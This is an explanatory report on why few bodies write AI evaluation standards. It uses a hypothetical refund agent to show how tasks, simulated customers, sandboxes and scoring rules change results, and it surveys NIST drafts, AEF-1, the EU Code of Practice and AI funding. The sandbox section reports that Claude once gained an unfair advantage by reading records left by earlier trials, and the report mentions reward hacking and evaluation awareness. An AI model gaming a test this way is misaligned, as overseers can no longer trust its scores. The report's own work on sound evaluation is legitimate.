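# Standards for AI evaluation: why few bodies write them, and what they would require

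## What an AI evaluation standard is

An AI evaluation is a structured test that gathers evidence about what an AI system can do or tends to do. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, companies run them before they buy one, and governments run them to judge whether a system is dangerous. A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body states requirements precisely enough for someone else to check whether they are met. Engineers have such standards for water pipes and electrical plugs, but very few for AI evaluations. Shea Brown, who runs the AI auditing firm BABL AI, calls the field "the Wild West" in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an article based on interviews with people who test AI systems for a living. Brown says that no hard standard defines how much testing is enough.

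### One evaluation, from question to report

Suppose a mail-order shop wants to hand its refund requests to an AI agent, meaning an AI model inside software that lets it act over many steps. The shop's policy allows refunds within 30 days. The agent may pay out up to $100 by itself and must pass anything larger to a member of staff. It can look up orders, check a customer's identity, issue a refund and send messages. The shop asks a third-party evaluator, an organisation that is neither the agent's developer nor its customer, to find out whether the agent is ready. (The shop and its figures are imaginary.)

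"Ready" has to be defined before a test can measure it. It could reasonably mean that honest customers get the refunds the policy allows. It could also mean that the agent resists cheats, in which case the right outcome may be a refusal or a call to a supervisor. *FraudBench* (2026), a benchmark for banking agents (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), differs from an earlier banking test on this point. A third meaning concerns how the customer feels afterwards. In *EIBench* (2026), a simulated customer demands a full refund 35 days after purchase, though the policy allows refunds only within 14 days, and threatens bad reviews. One model repeated the policy every turn and scored −0.81. Another also followed the policy, but acknowledged the customer's feelings and offered a workable fix, and scored +0.38. A scorer that checked only whether the shop had wrongly paid out would probably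 have rated the two the same. The degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency it claims to measure is called its construct validity.

The next part of a standard is its set of tasks. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from the developer of the Claude models, recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures and including cases where the agent should not act. The proportion of these cases affects the score. An agent that pays everyone who asks will score 80% if a fifth of the tasks call for a refusal, and 50% if half of them do. The guide also calls for tasks on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict, which can be hard to achieve. For example, a customer buys a lamp on 1 March, receives it on 9 March and asks for a refund on 3 April. The request comes 33 days after purchase and 25 days after delivery, and the shop's policy does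 not specify which date counts.

Someone also has to play the customer. Hiring people is slow and expensive, so evaluators commonly use a second language model, as in *τ-bench* (2024), a retail and airline test that later designs have copied. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the same agent on 115 of τ-bench's retail tasks with different models playing the customer. Changing only the customer model moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because each figure is an average of three runs with a spread of roughly three and a half points.

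The harness is the software around the model that gives it prompts, tools, memory and retries. One evaluator will use the shop's own harness, because customers will use it too. Another will build the best harness she can to find out what the model is capable of, which is called elicitation. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) treats claims about performance in use and claims about capability as different claims that need different set-ups, and adds the budget as a further choice. In cyber-attack exercises run by the UK's AI Security Institute, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher budget. A refund chat needs far less text, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to end it after ten turns or thirty.

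The agent then goes into a sandbox, a bounded and monitored computing environment. For this shop, the sandbox contains a copy of the order database and a fake payment service. The evaluator should restore it to a clean state before every trial (an attempt at a task). Anthropic's engineers once caught Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading records left behind by earlier trials. The evaluator also has to decide whether the fake payment service ever times out, as real ones do. An agent that retries after a time-out may pay the customer twice, and the evaluator will miss this error if the fake service never times out.

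Competent people disagree most openly about scoring. In τ-bench, the score depends on the final state of the database and on what the agent told the customer. Anthropic also advises grading the result over the path, because agents find valid routes that nobody anticipated. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that handle customer records, can also score the order of actions, and it penalises a forbidden attempt even when the tool blocked it. Both approaches are reasonable, since a blocked $900 refund costs the shop nothing but suggests that the agent might issue one if the block were missing.

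An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose an agent tries 40 tasks three times each, and the database ends up right in 102 of the 120 trials, a plain average of 85%. The agent got 26 tasks right all three times, 11 twice, two once and one never.

| Rule for counting a pass | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all trials | 102 of 120 trials, 85% |
| At least one of three trials succeeds | 39 of 40 tasks, 97.5% |
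| All three trials succeed | 26 of 40 tasks, 65% |
| All three succeed, with no forbidden attempt (six of the 26 tasks contain one) | 20 of 40 tasks, 50% |

The same logs can therefore yield any of four correct scores between 50% and 97.5%. Practitioners write the any-trial rule as pass@k and the all-trials rule as pass^k, where k is the number of trials. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. In Anthropic's example, an agent with a 75% chance of success on each trial passes three in a row only about 42% of the time. Anthropic favours pass^k for customer-facing agents.

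Some differences do come from mistakes. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" when the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task instructions were ambiguous, and that other tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. The model scored 95% after those bugs were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive harness. Because the harness also changed, the whole rise cannot be attributed to the fixes.

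The report comes last. It has to give more than the score, because a shop owner who reads only "85%" cannot tell which of the four scores it is. OpenAI wants evaluators to disclose the claim they tested, the tasks, the exact system and harness, the budget and the elicitation methods. They should also explain how they checked for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut that does not show the intended ability) and evaluation awareness (the model recognizing that it is being tested).

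### What separates a standard from other documents

ISO and IEC, two of the main international standards bodies, define a standard as a document that its drafters settle by consensus and a recognised body approves, and that sets out rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018, *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*). Because guidelines count, a document can be a standard even if it contains no requirement that anyone could fail. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says that a standard used for checking also needs precise wording and requirements that can be verified objectively. Some political scientists count any expert body's rules as standards, including those of business consortia and open-source communities, but *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi,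 rejects that usage as too broad to analyse. The choice of definition affects any claim that standards are scarce, since AI has plenty of evaluation standards in the loose sense and few in the strict one.

Unlike a law, a standard is voluntary. Under World Trade Organization rules, which DFAT's *Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT) in the WTO* summarises for Australian exporters, a mandatory requirement is a technical regulation rather than a standard, though a standard can become a regulation if a law mandates it. Some standards fall between voluntary and mandatory. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain European standards will be presumed to comply with the law.

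Guidance is advice, so an evaluator can depart from it without failing anything. For example, *Best Practice*, by the governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises third-party evaluators. It suggests setting aside 20 to 30% of the test items for the final run, figures described in a footnote as a rule of thumb. A standard would have to replace that with something like "at least 20%, chosen before tuning begins, with a record of which items". *Best Practice* also excludes agent evaluations, so the refund evaluator would have to look elsewhere for guidance on several of the decisions above.

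A benchmark is narrower than any of these. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, says in Fathom's article that a benchmark is a test, while an evaluation also involves setting the scope, choosing the methods, analysing the results and reporting them. A standard may specify a benchmark as its test method, as a pipe standard may specify a pressure test.

A company writes its own policy, such as the shop's 30-day rule or a developer's private threshold for releasing a model, and can change it at any time without asking anyone. OpenAI's playbook falls between policy and guidance. Much of it would be a sensible starting point for a standard, but OpenAI sells the models under test and asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through its own Codex software. A standards body would have to consider whether that request suits anyone else.

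### Standards for the test, the tester and the product

People who call for "AI evaluation standards" can mean three things. A *test standard* covers how to run the test. Electropedia's *testing standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's official vocabulary, includes sampling, statistical methods and the sequence of tests. For the refund agent, a test standard might require three trials per task, a clean sandbox for each trial and the name of the model that played the customer. A *product standard* sets what the product must achieve to be fit for its purpose. It might require the agent to succeed in all three trials on 95% of tasks and never pay out more than $100 unaided. A *tester standard* concerns the evaluator's competence and independence. It might require the evaluator to show that a second team can reproduce its scores, and to hold no stake in the agent's developer.

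Standards bodies deliberately separate what is tested and how from who does the testing. *Philosophy behind the concept*, a drafting note from the European standards body CEN, limits product and test standards to "WHAT and HOW, but not WHO", so the maker, the buyer or an outside laboratory can apply the same method to the same product.

A test standard is useful even without a pass mark, because it makes two vendors' scores comparable and lets the buyer decide what score is good enough. A pass mark is close to worthless unless a standard also specifies the test. The same refund agent could pass or fail a threshold of "at least 90%", depending on which row of the table the evaluator used.

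A product standard can also be precise but omit something important. Carnahan and Phelps describe a coffee pot standard that covers the electrical safety of the cord but not the heating element. A refund standard would have the same defect if it covered payments but not whether the agent revealed one customer's address to another. Carnahan and Phelps also prefer to specify performance rather than design, so a water pipe must withstand a given pressure but need not be copper. Similarly, a standard for the agent would limit wrong payments and let the developer choose the model and harness.

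### The chain that makes a standard count

A standard has no effect by itself, however well drafted. Once it is written, someone has to check products or practices against it, which is called conformity assessment. Someone also has to accredit the checkers, meaning formally recognise that they are competent, and someone has to refuse to buy or approve anything that does not meet the standard.

Workplace safety in the United States combines standards, testing and enforcement. Standards bodies write the safety requirements, and private laboratories test and certify products against them. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) decides which laboratories qualify, holds them to international standards for laboratories and certifiers, and audits them. OSHA also requires products used in workplaces to meet the safety requirements. *Conformity Assessment Considerations for Federal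 Agencies* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018) treats government purchasing as another reason to run such a scheme. Private buyers and insurers can also refuse products that don't meet the requirements.

The refund shop loses something if any link is missing. Without a written standard, the number it gets could be anywhere between 50% and 97.5%. Without an outside checker, it has only the vendor's word. Carnahan and Phelps accept a supplier's own declaration where the risk is low, penalties exist and someone can pull bad products from the market. An agent with a $100 limit might qualify, but the same agent approving insurance claims probably would not. Without accreditation, the shop cannot tell a competent evaluator from one that only seems competent. Brown says he would build accreditation first.

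Advocates of standards easily forget that someone must refuse products that don't meet them. Roberts and Ziosi explain that companies adopt some standards unprompted because they would lose business otherwise. For example, a railway carriage that doesn't fit the track earns nothing. Standards that protect other people from harm usually need a push from regulators, customers or concern for reputation. Their interviewees reported that take-up of international AI standards was low because such incentives were lacking. Evaluation standards mostly protect other people, so their adoption depends a good deal on buyer demand, meaning pressure from those who buy, insure or finance a product and would bear the loss if it failed.

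### Advocacy, policy research and standards writing

Whether standards work is short of money depends on what counts as standards work. The simplest way to classify such work is by what it is meant to produce.

*Advocacy* aims to change a decision. A campaign for a law that makes shops test their refund agents is advocacy, and so is a letter urging a government to adopt a particular standard, even if an engineer wrote it. *Policy research* aims to produce a finding or a recommendation, which its readers may use or ignore. Roberts and Ziosi's study of AI standards, based on interviews with 50 experts, is policy research even though it is entirely about standards. *Standards writing* aims to produce text for a recognised body to approve. The work includes deciding whether "forbidden attempt" covers a payment that the tool blocked, running the draft method in several laboratories to see whether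 their scores agree, and attending meetings until the committee accepts a wording.

Standards writing in this sense does not always produce a strict standard. In 2025, NIST proposed to draft a high-level standard on AI testing for international bodies to take up, and said in its outline that it did not expect to prescribe specific methods. That counts as standards writing, but the standard would leave most of the refund evaluator's choices open.

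Comments on other people's drafts are harder to classify. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, recommends an appendix of separate guidance for advanced general-purpose AI and refers to the Forum's own technical reports for the practices. The submission is standards writing by its output, because it proposes content for the document. The members' obvious interest in the outcome makes it look like advocacy, but motive is a poor basis for classifying budgets because every participant has one.

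Building a benchmark is technical research, which falls outside all three. A grant for it counts as funding for standards only if it also pays someone to turn the results into requirements.

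## Who writes standards for AI evaluation today

At least ten bodies write about how to evaluate AI systems, or plan to. General advice is even more common. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) collects over 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports for organisations that adopt AI. Many of these organisations lack the time and staff to work through the recommendations.

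The claim that standards are scarce is true in a narrower sense. Few of these documents set requirements for running a test that are specific enough to show clearly when an evaluator has broken them, and only one has much legal weight today. None of the documents below appears to settle the choices the refund evaluator faced, such as how many trials to run or what counts as a pass.

### Guidance from governments

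In the United States, NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) do most of this work. CAISI evaluates frontier models in partnership with AI companies. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards, according to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026). This task is advisory and gives CAISI no power over evaluators.

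The centre's main text on test methods is NIST AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmarks, where software scores the answers without a person judging each one. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the notice that accompanied the draft in January 2026, lists three parts: setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft covers benchmarks for agents as well as language models. CAISI expects to write voluntary guidelines for other kinds of evaluation later.

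AI 800-2 is probably not final. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, NIST still listed the text as an initial public draft in June, and international guidance from July cites that draft. NIST had asked commenters which practices were established and which were only emerging, so the drafters may not have known how much of the text was ready to become a requirement. One reply, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), drew on research into the reliability of agents, which was the difference between 65% and 97.5% in the refund example. NIST has also published AI 800-3, on statistical models for benchmark results, and introduced it in its *New Report*.

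NIST's other recent draft, AI 200-2, takes almost the opposite approach. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a four-stage method that an organisation can use to design its own assessment (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). The assessment consists of "Events" and "Tools" that produce data on "Blocks", which relate to whatever the organisation wants to measure. The refund shop might use a week of simulated chats as an Event and collect data on wrong payments. NIST wants the framework to capture real-world outcomes and to suit anything from a statistical model to an agent. Because the framework is so flexible, two shops could follow it faithfully, build different tests and end up with scores that nobody can compare. The comment period closed on 6 October 2026.

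NIST also runs its own tests. In July, Defense One (2026) reported on NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme, in which developers volunteer their models for tasks on data they are not meant to train on. NIST supplies the data, metrics and scoring, so all participants take the same test. The first tasks involve analysing images from quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they don't help a shop evaluate an agent that handles refunds.

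The broadest agreement among governments comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are public bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The network met in San Diego in December 2025 and published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes *Best Practice*, which followed in July, as the network's first guidance document.

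Some of the advice in *Best Practice* is nearly specific enough for a standard. For example, it says that evaluators who use a language model as a grader should check the model's verdicts against human judgements on a representative sample. A standard would also have to state how large the sample must be and how often the model and the humans must agree, and *Best Practice* gives neither figure.

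The members also differ in how much testing they do. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, found that in the network's three published joint tests, the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. In a 2025 exercise on agents, Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili, but Adan and colleagues found no record that they ran a model. The consensus may therefore rest on the practical experience of a few institutes.

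This guidance is voluntary, although a buyer could write it into a contract. If the refund shop required a test "in line with *Best Practice*", it would have trouble proving a breach, because *Best Practice* leaves so many decisions to the evaluator.

### The formal standards committees

ISO and IEC develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which is a recognised standards body in the strict sense. Its technical specification TS 25058 (ISO/IEC, 2024) gives guidance on evaluating an AI system with a quality model, which divides quality into separate characteristics. According to the AI Standards Hub, an online catalogue, the specification contains no exact metrics or thresholds because these vary from system to system. The specification leaves the details of test methods to other standards, such as a general series on software testing. With this specification alone,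 the refund evaluator would know which qualities to assess but would have no agreed method for assessing them.

A more direct standard on AI testing may come from the outline that NIST published in 2025. NIST planned to write a "zero draft" with public input and then hand it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in SC 42. INCITS/AI would then have to propose it as a new project, and SC 42 would have to accept the proposal before starting its usual consensus process. NIST does not expect to maintain the text after handing it over.

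The engineering association IEEE has got further with a different kind of document, P8000.1. By April 2026, a working group had approved its first draft, which contains a method and criteria for scoring the trustworthiness of AI systems, including their robustness, safety, transparency, privacy and fairness. Such a score covers far more than whether an agent pays the right refunds, though a buyer might like to have it.

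In Europe, the most important committee is JTC 21, which the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC run together. It writes the standards that support the AI Act, and it missed the April 2025 deadline set in the European Commission's 2023 request. One of the main drafts, prEN 18286, covers quality management. Hlido, which rates AI products and plans to align its reviews with the draft, lists it as still at the enquiry stage, when outsiders can comment. Hlido expects a final version around the last quarter of 2026, about a year and a half after the deadline.

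The late standards also delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. In *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved these duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay to the standards was a stated reason. When the Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025, it tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards and other support for companies. The Commission evidently thought that companies could not reasonably meet the duties without the technical detail.

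Even if prEN 18286 had been ready on time, it would have done little to help the refund evaluator. Hlido describes it as covering documentation, traceability, impartiality, evidence and corrective action. A company could do all of these well and still test its agent with a fake payment service that never fails.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding rule on evaluation. Developers sign it voluntarily, but the duties behind it are law, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that the result reflects what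 the evaluator set out to test rather than a flaw in the set-up, such as the grader that rejected "96.12". External validity means that the result holds outside the test, and reproducibility means that another team could obtain the same result.

These are the right properties to ask for, but the Code doesn't specify how much evidence is enough. If an evaluator tests a model's hacking ability on a small imitation network with no defenders, experts may disagree about whether the test is a fair proxy for an attack on a company. A regulator can raise that question under the Code, but the Code provides no measurement that would settle it. The Code also applies only to the developer of the underlying model, so a company that builds a refund agent on top of that model has no duties under it.

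The European Commission has started to consider who should evaluate AI models. Its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence. The report is not binding, but it could become the basis of a standard for evaluators.

### What developers and evaluators write for themselves

The large developers acknowledge that standards are missing. In its August report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how outsiders can check a developer's evaluations, apply their own methods or supply expertise the developer lacks. The report also covers reviews of test design, where an outsider might ask whether a hacking exercise measures real offensive ability or only skill at puzzles. But the Forum presents these as practices its members use or are considering. It says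 that prescribed standards do not yet exist, which makes assessors' results difficult to compare.

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). It would reportedly be called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and be modeled on FINRA, the industry-run body that supervises US brokers (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). People familiar with the plan told The Information that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027 without government oversight (*Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*).

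The comparison with FINRA is weak on this point. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which the US securities regulator oversees. A developer could presumably decline to join the new authority, and Meta may well do so. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* calls for common measurements and incident reporting across countries, so the company's ambitions extend beyond a body of three developers.

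Evaluators have written a more checkable text. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, which has twelve member organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, a standard and checklist of about 19 pages. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, founded and chairs the forum, according to its *Governance*. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, an invitation to the launch in San Diego, lists speakers from several evaluators, including METR and SecureBio.

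AEF-1 mostly concerns evaluators and the terms on which developers give them access. According to Adan and colleagues' summary, evaluators need at least to be able to make open-ended queries to the model, and ideally to have access to its internals. They also need enough computing power to repeat and vary their tests, enough time, and the freedom to choose their methods and present their own conclusions. Adan and colleagues object that this assumes evaluators already have enough access to be worth assessing, an amount that many African teams lack.

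Some of the clauses are specific enough that a critic can point to gaps in them. One checklist item covers whether staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects to the word "simultaneously" because it lets through people who have just left the company or are about to join it. In METR's assessment of Anthropic, one evaluator was discussing a job with Anthropic, and METR could still correctly answer "No". The journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman also points out that AEF-1 bars the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly bar a competitor from doing so, though the evaluator must disclose any stake the competitor holds.

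The forum could fix both clauses in a few lines. Bak-Coleman could find the faults because the text is specific, and faults are harder to find in advice to "consider" conflicts of interest. Redrafting would not be enough to resolve his complaint about funding. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces many of the forum's members to the same group of charities and to people who have moved between evaluators and AI companies.

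AEF-1 applies only where evaluators and developers accept it. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about evaluators who work inside AI companies, mentions early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. All three employ at least one of the AEF-1 authors listed in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), so these examples do not show adoption outside the drafting group. The letter's signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, want such conditions to become standard and enforceable. They ask, for instance, that evaluators receive no payment that depends on their findings and have access comparable to that of a company's highly privileged staff.

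The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit think tank, is a founding member of the forum, and its staff helped to write AEF-1. Miles Brundage, who cofounded AVERI and used to work at OpenAI, calls AEF-1 an early "bronze standard" in *The Launch of AVERI* and wants a more detailed "gold standard" for audits of frontier developers. He says the gold standard would have to settle questions such as when auditors should see information about a model's training and whether they should use laptops issued by the company. AVERI has also helped to define levels of assurance for such audits. It plans pilot audits but does not intend to become a major auditor. It has no formal authority, so it expects to rely on "soft pressure". It also researches policy and campaigns for audits, so it does all three kinds of work that the previous section distinguished.

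Even a good standard for testers needs a body to apply it. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists proposes a new body to accredit and fund evaluators, because developers currently run the safety tests themselves or choose the firm that does. This would add the accreditation that Brown wanted to build first, but so far it is only a proposal.

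### Agents, real use and sandboxes

The gap is clearest in what *Best Practice* leaves out. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science limited the document to existing automated tests. Besides agent evaluations, it omits tests of propensity (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), the interpretation of results, the building of new tests, attempts to break a model's safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps its users. Some of these omissions also affect the refund shop, because how readily the agent pays a cheat depends partly on propensity, and the owner needs someone to interpret the score.

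*Best Practice* defines sandboxes in its glossary and, in a passage on cheating, advises evaluators to sandbox their environments "carefully", which is too vague for an auditor to check. For sandbox configuration and other questions about agents, the network refers readers to four texts: NIST's AI 800-2, which is apparently still a draft; METR's example protocol, which shows how one evaluator works; and two research papers, on the reliability of agents and the design of agent benchmarks. Evaluators can learn a good deal from all four, but none is a standard that a buyer could hold them to.

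Ecological validity, or whether test tasks and conditions represent real use well enough for the result to carry over, gets somewhat more attention. *Best Practice* recommends that a test reflect the conditions of use "as far as is practical". For a customer-facing application, the prompts, style of interaction and difficulty of the tasks should approximate real ones. This is good advice for the refund shop, whose customers write angry messages and forget their order numbers. But *Best Practice* doesn't explain how the evaluator can show that her simulated customers are close enough to the real ones, or what to do if they are not.

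Governments may fill part of the gap soon. In a post accompanying *Best Practice*, Singapore's AI Safety Institute discusses how to build realistic test environments and representative datasets for whole AI systems. UK AISI says the network will give particular attention to agents in its next round of best practices. This work would probably produce more guidance, which a standards body would still have to turn into requirements.

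The table sets out the position in late 2026, with the reported plan for an industry authority as it stood in September.

| Body | Document | Scope | Force | Ecological validity and sandboxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST (CAISI) | AI 800-2, apparently still a draft | Automated benchmarks for language models and agents | Voluntary | Advice on both |
| NIST | AI 200-2, draft of August 2026 | Assessments that each organisation designs for itself | Voluntary | Aims at real-world outcomes; no common sandbox design |
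| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | *Best Practice*, July 2026 | Existing automated tests, excluding agents | Voluntary | Short advice on real use; refers readers elsewhere for sandbox configuration |
| ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 | TS 25058, 2024 | Quality of AI systems | Voluntary | Leaves details of test methods to other standards |
| CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 | prEN 18286, draft | Quality management in companies | Meant to support compliance with the AI Act | Concerns management, not test design |
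| IEEE | P8000.1, draft | Scoring of trustworthiness | Voluntary | Scores broad principles; neither is a stated focus |
| European Union | Code of Practice, Appendix 3 | The most capable general-purpose models | Voluntary to sign; helps signatories show compliance with the law | Requires external validity; no detailed sandbox design |
| Frontier Model Forum | Report on third-party assessments, August 2025 | Outside checks on frontier developers | None; describes members' practices | Discusses the validity of tests; sets no sandbox requirements |
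| AI Evaluator Forum | AEF-1, December 2025 | Evaluators' independence, access and resources | Voluntary | Neither is among its main conditions |
| AVERI | Contributed to AEF-1; wants a "gold standard" | Audits of frontier developers | None | No standard of its own yet |
| Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | None as of September 2026; planned authority | Frontier AI | Undecided | Undecided |

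## How much money goes to advocacy, research and standards

Counting election spending, far more money goes into AI politics than into AI evaluation standards. Committees focused on AI spent $79 million on the 2026 US congressional elections, while CAISI, the government centre that tests frontier models, has about $11 million a year. It is much less clear whether the nonprofit groups that lobby for AI safety between elections get more money than standards work does, and some people who have studied those groups think their advocacy is underfunded.

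None of the budgets below lists spending on writing evaluation standards separately, so the amount is an inference. Most of the figures are American, partly because US law requires political committees to report what they raise and spend.

### Election spending

Most of the election money passes through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates they support. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) takes the $79 million total, which covers 68 House and Senate seats, from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Of the two main networks, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, while Public First, whose major backers include Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

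In White's tracker, Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* lists $80.8 million raised and $37.6 million spent for or against candidates. More than 90% of the money raised came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who together gave $50 million, and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, who gave $25 million. The tracker's page on the safety-backed network, Citation Needed's *Public First*, puts its spending at $23.3 million in late October. Anthropic employees, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, had given the network's committees about $3.2 million in their own names.

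The industry side was not always ahead. In June, Fortune (2026) counted $22 million from "pro-innovation" groups and nearly $28 million from "pro-safety" ones. Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million in a single race for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's AI safety law. Bores lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety.

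Fundraising totals are larger and harder to interpret. Leading the Future told NOTUS (2026) that it and its affiliates, including nonprofits, raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Citation Needed lists large gifts from those months that total only about $50.5 million. Much of the difference may have gone to the affiliated nonprofit, which does not have to name its donors.

The safety-backed side also has undisclosed donors. According to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), the nonprofit behind the Public First committees had raised more than $80 million by the end of June. Anthropic has disclosed giving it $20 million, and Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from using that money on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculates that at least $5.5 million of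 what the nonprofit passed to super PACs came from undisclosed donors other than Anthropic.

Money spent is a better basis for comparison than money raised. These groups pass money to one another, so adding up what each has raised would count some dollars twice. Leading the Future, for example, moved $20 million to two affiliated committees in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Money raised may also sit unused. An anonymous tracker, *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), lists two Meta committees that held $65 million between them and were dormant in June.

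Election spending can affect whether a law later requires AI companies to test their models, but it does not fund research on how to run the tests.

### What the US government pays for

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had at most $10 million in authorised funding in 2024/25, according to the Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* (2024). The UK, the EU, Canada and Singapore had all announced more for their institutes, although the United States invested far more in AI than any of them.

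Congress was still cautious in the 2026 budget. The spending agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, set aside "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research and measurement, but only "up to" $10 million to expand that work through CAISI. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* lists the resulting figures as $56 million for all of NIST's AI work and $11 million for CAISI.

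NIST has asked for much more. The submission would raise CAISI's budget to $27 million in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, give the target as $28 million, and the difference appears to be an adjustment for inflation. AI is the only programme for which NIST requested an increase, in a budget that would cut the agency's total from $1.85 billion to $854 million. (About two-thirds of that cut is one-off projects that Congress had added.)

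CAISI may not get the increase. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* (2026) shows that the Senate's version of the bill was still a draft awaiting committee work on 12 November. In June, a House committee approved a separate bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Even if that bill became law, Congress would still have to provide the money separately.

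Even the full increase would mostly pay for testing AI systems, with any standards a by-product. NIST would spend $11 million of it on rapid testing of new AI systems from the United States and abroad, and $5 million on researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The request's only performance measure is the number of evaluation reports CAISI publishes, which would be eight in 2027 with the increase and four without it. Only one of the 34 posts the request would create has "standards" in its title, an "AI Standards Architect" on $143,913 a year. Other staff may well help write guidance, since CAISI produced the AI 800-2 draft with a far smaller budget.

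The rest of NIST's $56 million covers a wide range of work. In a March update, NIST (2026) listed tests of generative AI, tools for detecting deepfakes, security for AI data centres and a cybersecurity profile for AI, along with its zero drafts for standards bodies. By then NIST had outlined two zero drafts, first one on testing and then one on documenting datasets and models, but had not released the full text of either. The update does not give the cost of the zero drafts, but it is probably a small part of the total, because outlining a document takes far fewer people than building test systems.

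### Grants and nonprofits

AVERI, the think tank that helped write AEF-1, is one of the few organisations in this field with a public fundraising target. It had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted to fund 14 staff for two years, according to Kahn (2026), *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. The full target comes to about $460,000 per employee per year, including non-salary costs. Its funders include Coefficient Giving, Halcyon Futures, Fathom, an AI insurer and some non-executive employees of frontier AI companies. Only part of the $7.5 million pays for standards work, because AVERI also does research and advocacy.

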